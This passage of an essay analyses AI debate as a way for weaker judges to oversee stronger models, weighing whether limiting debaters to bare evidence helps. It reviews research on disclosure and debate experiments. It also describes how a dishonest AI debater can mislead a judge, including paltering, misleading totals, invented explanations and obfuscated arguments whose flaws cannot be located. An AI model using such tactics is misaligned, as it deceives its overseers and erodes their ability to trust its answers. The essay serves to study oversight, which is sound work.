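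Costello and colleagues also tested a correction. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up lower than before the original conversation. A debate opponent could supply the same rebuttals, but nobody would tell the judge which side was lying, and a debater who palters makes few false claims to rebut.

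The accuracy instruction also left the models free to explain, draw comparisons and tell stories, so the experiment supports checking facts but doesn't show whether banning explanation would help further. None of these studies had two debaters argue over a question with a known answer. The political questions had no agreed answer, and although nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, each person heard only one side before the researchers measured their beliefs.

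### When rivals bring out the truth

Economists have studied a situation closer to debate, in which interested parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In the simplest case, a party has no opponent. Suppose hospitals can publish their survival rates or keep them secret. The best hospital publishes. Patients assume that every silent hospital is worse, so the second-best publishes to set itself apart, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. Patients learn everything without hearing from an opponent, but only if they know which figures exist and treat silence as bad news.

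Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition can replace this suspicion. They found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker needs less prior knowledge and less skill at interpreting silence, because each side wants to show what the other hides. Gentzkow and Kamenica later summarized the condition for full disclosure: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.

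Debate meets that condition, since the honest side always wants the judge to know the truth. This is a strong argument that bare evidence can be enough, but it assumes that the parties can show all their evidence and that the judge understands what it implies. A word limit can prevent the parties from showing everything, and a judge who has seen the entire table of hospital figures may still misread it and choose South.

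### Five facts and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out what a judge can do when there isn't time to hear all the evidence. In their model, each of five equally important facts favors one of two answers, so there are 32 possible cases. The right answer is the one that most of the facts favor. The debaters know all five facts, but each may show only facts that favor their own side, and the judge has time to see only two facts.

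If each debater shows one fact and the judge takes both at face value, the score is one-all in 30 of the 32 cases. The judge then has to guess and will be wrong in about 15 of them. But a cleverer rule reduces the errors to three:

| The first debater shows | The second debater wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
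| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

The rule works because the judge also learns from what the second debater can't show. If the first debater shows fact 1 and the second doesn't answer with fact 2, then fact 2 must favor the first debater. The best rule makes four errors if one debater shows both facts, and an average of five if the two debaters show one each at the same time.

People seem to follow something like this rule without a table. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to defend the claim that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent showed that it had worsened in Bangkok. The students could answer with equally good evidence from Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, and half chose Manila. When another 62 students had to answer evidence about Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels. Someone who answers evidence about Bangkok with evidence about Cairo seems to admit that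 education didn't improve in Manila.

The precise rule is awkward to use in real debates, because everyone has to know it in advance and agree on what the five facts are. A simpler rule, that debaters must answer a city with another from the same region, leads to seven errors. Still, well-designed rules can recover much of what a limit hides without requiring debaters to explain anything.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention another procedure that makes no errors. One debater claims, without proof, that three facts favor their side, and the other wins by showing that one of the three does not. The judge has to see proof of only one fact. The procedure works because a debater can make a true list of three exactly when they have the right answer.

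### Ten operations

The hospital debate can show how much these rules matter. Suppose now that both hospitals perform the same ten types of operation, each equally often. For each type, the better hospital saves one more patient in every hundred. North is better for seven types and South for three, so there are ten facts of equal weight.

North is better for seven types and South for three. If each debater may state only three facts, the honest debater names three types for which North is better, and the dishonest debater names all three for which South is better. The judge sees a tie and has to guess. Without the limit, the judge would see seven facts for North and three for South. A limit of four would also be enough to show that North is ahead, because the dishonest debater has only three facts to state.

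It is the debaters' freedom to choose that creates the tie, more than the limit itself. If someone drew six of the ten facts at random, North would be ahead in five draws out of six and never behind. Other rules could also help:

| Rule | What the judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each side chooses three facts | A tie | 50% |
| A random draw picks six facts | North ahead, or occasionally a tie | 92% |
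| The facts are in random order, and the first side to reach three wins | Usually North reaching three first | 92% |
| One side lists six facts, and the other wins by disproving one | A true list for North, or a false one for South | 100% |
| Each side shows everything | Seven to three | 100% |

The third rule adapts an idea that Glazer and Rubinstein credit to Fishman and Hagerty, in which showing a later fact amounts to admitting that the earlier ones were unfavorable. The fourth rule adapts the procedure with lists.

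So when both sides agree on which facts count and how much, bare claims can make up for everything the honest side loses to a ban on explanation. The fourth premise is then false, provided the designer chooses good rules. But the procedure with lists can't settle a disagreement about whether the facts are equally important.

### One sentence about what the facts show

Under the rule that each side chooses three facts, the honest debater could break the tie with one extra sentence:

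> The ten operations are equally common and the gaps are equally large, so the hospital that leads in more of them is safer. South leads in only three.

This tells the judge how the six visible facts relate to the question, and that South's defender has no more to show. The judge can also test it by asking the opponent for a fourth operation.

But a dishonest debater could imitate it. Suppose South's three operations are on the heart, the brain and the lungs:

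> Nobody can live without a heart, a brain and lungs, so the safer hospital is the one that leads in operations on those organs.

South does lead in those operations, and people can't live without those organs, but the conclusion after "so" doesn't follow. The number of deaths is what matters to patients, and the gap in deaths between the hospitals is no larger for these operations than for the others. The honest side can point this out, but only with another sentence of explanation.

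Without either sentence, the judge guesses and is right half the time. If the rules allow both, the judge is right as often as the honest sentence wins, so allowing explanation improves accuracy here if the honest sentence wins more than half the time. A designer can't assume it will, since false explanations of news headlines were at least as persuasive as true ones, though nobody was there to contradict them.

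The honest debater could instead state a total. Out of every 1,000 patients, North saves four more than South. This bare claim is easy to check and settles the question without any argument about which organs matter most.

However, the dishonest debater in the earlier example also cited a total, and that one was misleading. Comparing totals is fair when both hospitals treat the same mix of patients, as they do with the ten operations, but not when one takes most of the difficult cases. The rule would let a debater state how many difficult cases each hospital takes, but not explain why that affects whether the totals can be compared fairly.

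## Questions that bare evidence can settle and questions that it cannot

The judge can answer one version of the hospital debate from the totals alone, but in the other has to understand why the totals are misleading. So the objection's first premise, that the right answer to a hard question depends on concepts the judge lacks, is true of only some hard questions. A question can also be hard because the judge hasn't seen a document, because an argument has too many steps to read, or because the honest side knows the answer but can't explain how it knows.

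### Answers that a debater can quote

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues made questions about science-fiction stories hard by hiding the stories from the judge. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debating team, as debaters and judges. Two debaters who had read the story defended rival answers in writing. Each had 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who had twice as much space and defended the wrong answer half the time.

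Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with a single adviser (*p* = 0.04). Advisers quoted slightly more per round than both debaters together (402 characters against 362), but this didn't make up for the lack of an opponent. Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts with an adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. Michael and colleagues suspect that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters can support each claim with less evidence.

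Only about two dozen debates ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of these, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Only 4% involved an answer that required a large inference beyond the text. So a failure to understand a concept was seldom the problem, but one reason may be that the debaters were free to explain.

Khan and colleagues later used AI debaters on the same kind of question. People judged 88% of debates correctly, compared with 78% of sessions with a single adviser. AI judges were correct in 76% of debates and 54% of single-adviser sessions. When people misjudged a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

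The same team also ran a test that comes close to a ban on explanation. Debaters gave an AI judge only quotations, only arguments or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers concluded that any free text helped the dishonest side, which means that *d* was larger than *h* when debaters added arguments to their quotations. They still allowed arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural.

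This is good evidence for a ban when the questions are of this kind, with two reservations. First, the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model that favored longer arguments even when they were worse. In a study by Parrish and colleagues, people who read quotations from a story they could also consult did little or no worse when arguments were added. Second, the result depended on the tool that checked quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. Even with the tool, AI judges sometimes believed quotations it had marked as unverified.

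Debate helped AI judges little in later work that hid nothing from them, so much of its benefit here probably came from finding passages. The choice of passages matters too. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, judges were no more accurate with a debate (78%) than with an adviser (80%), and GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as human debaters did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went beyond choosing the best of several drafts and trained the debaters, which made judges more accurate.

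Debate can also help when no text is hidden from the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser. This comparison again measures the value of an opponent, and both formats allowed more than quotations.

### Proofs that a machine can check

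A judge can sometimes reach a reliable verdict on an argument that nobody has read in full. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

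Their certificate rests on four checks:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

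Sutherland (2026) wrote in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

None of these checks requires an account of why the hypothesis is true. A judge who has never heard of a complex number can rely on the verdict, so the first premise is false for one of the hardest questions in mathematics. An explanation couldn't make the verdict more reliable, though a fluent one might lead a judge to doubt a correct result from the checker. Understanding the proof does require explanation, and the communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

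Explanation may still matter at the first of the four checks. A dishonest debater could offer a valid proof of a weaker statement that looks much the same, and a judge who can't read Lean would need help to see the difference. Experts had already checked the formal statement of a famous conjecture, but with a new question the debaters would have to argue about whether the formal version means the same thing as the original.

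Few everyday questions have a formal version, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes how a person can sometimes check a claim in pieces without following the whole argument. Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements about speakers and rooms. The organizer picks requirements at random and checks each against fixed records. If the schedule fails 20 of the requirements, 14 random picks will reveal at least one failure more than 95% of the time, however cleverly the AI argues.

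The method has limits that matter for long arguments. If only one requirement fails, the organizer needs 299 random picks for the same assurance, so checking the whole list once would be better. Checking errors also add up, so an organizer who does each check correctly 99% of the time will wrongly reject a perfect schedule in about 13% of reviews with 14 checks. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these limits, but their simulations used AI models instead of people, so they don't show how reliably people check.

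### Evidence whose bearing the judge can't see

The question about the ice cube with the air bubble is different, because the judge can look up every fact the honest debater lists and still not see how those facts relate to the water level. The first premise is true here, and the honest debater can either teach the judge the missing concept or replace it with a longer argument made of steps the judge already understands.

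*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's follow-up to the physics debates, shows how long the second route can be. They wrote out honest arguments for two puzzles as trees of small claims. One tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. At the ends of its branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favor the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. In the other tree, about icebergs, the honest side would probably have lost if the debate had reached one particular claim. The honest side would have had to go back and account for every force on the iceberg, including the slight lift from the surrounding air.

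A concept is valuable because it can shorten an argument, as a rough calculation shows. If a judge is 99% sure of each step in a 60-step argument, and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 55% sure that all the steps are right. If one principle about floating objects reduces the argument to four steps, the judge should be 96% sure. A ban lets the honest debater state the principle but not show the judge how to use it. If the judge can't use it unaided, the debater has to rely on the 60-step argument.

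Barnes and Christiano believe experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to that standard in steps a layperson can check. Experiments by William Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe, support this view. When each judge saw only one step of an argument, their judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

This makes a high *h* likely, but *d* may be high too, because the ban removes false explanations, such as the bather climbing out of the tub, along with true ones. In a fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues cite, explanations from a language model helped people work faster but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. Judges in Carro and colleagues' study did gain from debates about unfamiliar technical claims, but nobody ran the same debates without explanation. So there is good reason to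 think the premise is true for these questions, but much less evidence that the ban hurts the honest side more than the dishonest side.

A question can move out of this group. If the judge can watch the ice melt, a photograph settles the question. A designer could also have someone with no stake in the verdict teach judges about floating objects before the debate, then restrict the debaters to claims.

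### Knowledge without reasons

Barnes and Christiano distinguish what someone knows through step-by-step reasoning from what they know by generalizing from many examples. An experienced birdwatcher may recognize a distant hawk by the way it flies without being able to list the signs. An AI system that has learned from millions of cases may know a great deal this way.

A ban on explanation takes little from an honest debater in that position, who has no explanation to give. Allowing explanations could even do harm, because the dishonest debater can invent a tidy reason for the wrong bird, while the honest one can only repeat its answer or make up a reason that played no part in its judgment. Bare evidence may serve the honest debater better. The judge can check a short claim such as "This debater was right about 950 of its last 1,000 birds" if someone later confirmed what those birds were,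 but no such record exists for questions whose right answers nobody ever learns.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The honest side may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is, just as someone can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If *p* is a prime number other than 2, dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give the factors 3 and 5. Better tests of this kind work quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

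Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater says that the number has no factors below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows from a test that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which. The dishonest debater then splits each range into smaller ones. Whichever small range the judge examines almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge finds no mistake.

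This is an obfuscated argument, with a flaw that not even its author can locate. Barnes and Christiano explain how a dishonest debater can build one in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, but each looks like something an honest debater might say.

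A ban on explanation would stop the honest side from telling the judge that checking the short proof behind its test is far easier than finding the huge number's factors. This comparison could help the judge, because if the opponent has found no mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that the number is prime.

In the physics puzzles, Barnes and Christiano found no such difference to point out. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. An honest argument can also be long, and one error might ruin it. Each debater can therefore claim that the other's argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

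More room for explanation doesn't solve the problem of obfuscation, because the judge may already understand every step. The judge needs to know where the argument fails, and the honest debater doesn't know. Dishonest debaters also used obfuscation in free-text debates, although it was less clear that it helped them there, because they had easier tricks available. Obfuscation therefore limits debate whether or not the designer bans explanation, and it usually has little effect on how well the ban works.

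### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 25% chance of being false. The prover must then choose one and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. It will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimate is wrong by 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way a second time, the error falls to about 6 points, and a third time reduces it to less than 2. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains little from a flaw it can't locate.

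An honest prover is in a better position because it knows which subclaims are true. If the estimator rates those subclaims too low, the prover can keep choosing the worst estimate until the estimator contradicts itself or a human judge decides the final question.

This guarantee for the honest prover holds only if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument and the argument ends in questions that people judge correctly. The argument must also be stable. Suppose 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear only if at least 20 of those 80 findings were reversed, so small doubts about each study hardly matter. A long mathematical proof is much less stable, since one false step can invalidate it. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use estimates for the rest.

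The guarantees also apply to average rewards, not to the verdict in every debate. The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and more than a billion for ten, so the argument must be split into only a few subclaims at each step. The main theorem originally used a faulty definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in a 2026 revision. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

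Neither side has to explain anything to the judge until the final question. The prover makes claims and the estimator gives numbers, so a ban would leave most of the method intact. But the method doesn't help the birdwatcher, who has no argument to divide into subclaims.

### Knowing the answer or getting it across

The objection to a ban assumes that the honest side has the answer and struggles to convey it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a way to check this assumption, through the experiments with code and logic problems mentioned earlier. A strong AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge saw the whole problem. For comparison, the proposer sometimes defended its solution without a critic.

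The team tested five pairs of strong and weak models. It scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions, so that a judge who approved everything would score badly. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so almost all of the critic's information about which solutions were right reached the judge.

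This happened even when the judge was much weaker. In one pair, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. Many useful criticisms were also easy to check, such as an input on which a program gave the wrong output. Debaters limited to bare claims and evidence could still make a criticism like that.

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In one pair, 67% to 82% of correct verdicts rested on the judge's own checking without a critic, and 16% to 31% did with one. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. They call their account a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs.

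When a judge can test the solutions, the limit thus seems to be mainly what the critic knows. This may not generalize, because in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a frozen solver, the critic learned which solutions were right but had trouble convincing the judge. Neither experiment restricted the critic to bare claims or included questions like the ice cube one, where people lack a concept.

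In the table, a positive cost means that a ban hurts the honest side more than the dishonest side, and a negative cost means the opposite. The costs are rough judgments.

| Kind of question | What the ban removes | Likely differential cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage contains the answer, and the judge can trust quotations | Comments on the quotations | Zero or negative | Moderate: experiments with people and AI judges, but the clearest result comes from one AI judge |
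| A machine can check every step | Help with understanding the proof | Zero, if experts have confirmed that the formal statement matches the question | Strong |
| The judge can test a criticism, as with code | Comments on the test | Small | Weak to moderate: five pairs of models, and no test of a ban |
| The judge has the facts but lacks a concept | The short route through the concept | Positive and perhaps large, unless false explanations lose as much | Weak: physics debates without a comparison of accuracy |
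| The honest side knows from many examples and can't give reasons | Little from the honest side, and invented reasons from the dishonest side | Zero or negative | Very weak: reasoning only |
| Neither side can find the flaw in a long argument | Any account of why one argument is easier to check than the other | Usually close to zero | Weak: examples from experimenters, and proofs that depend on stability |
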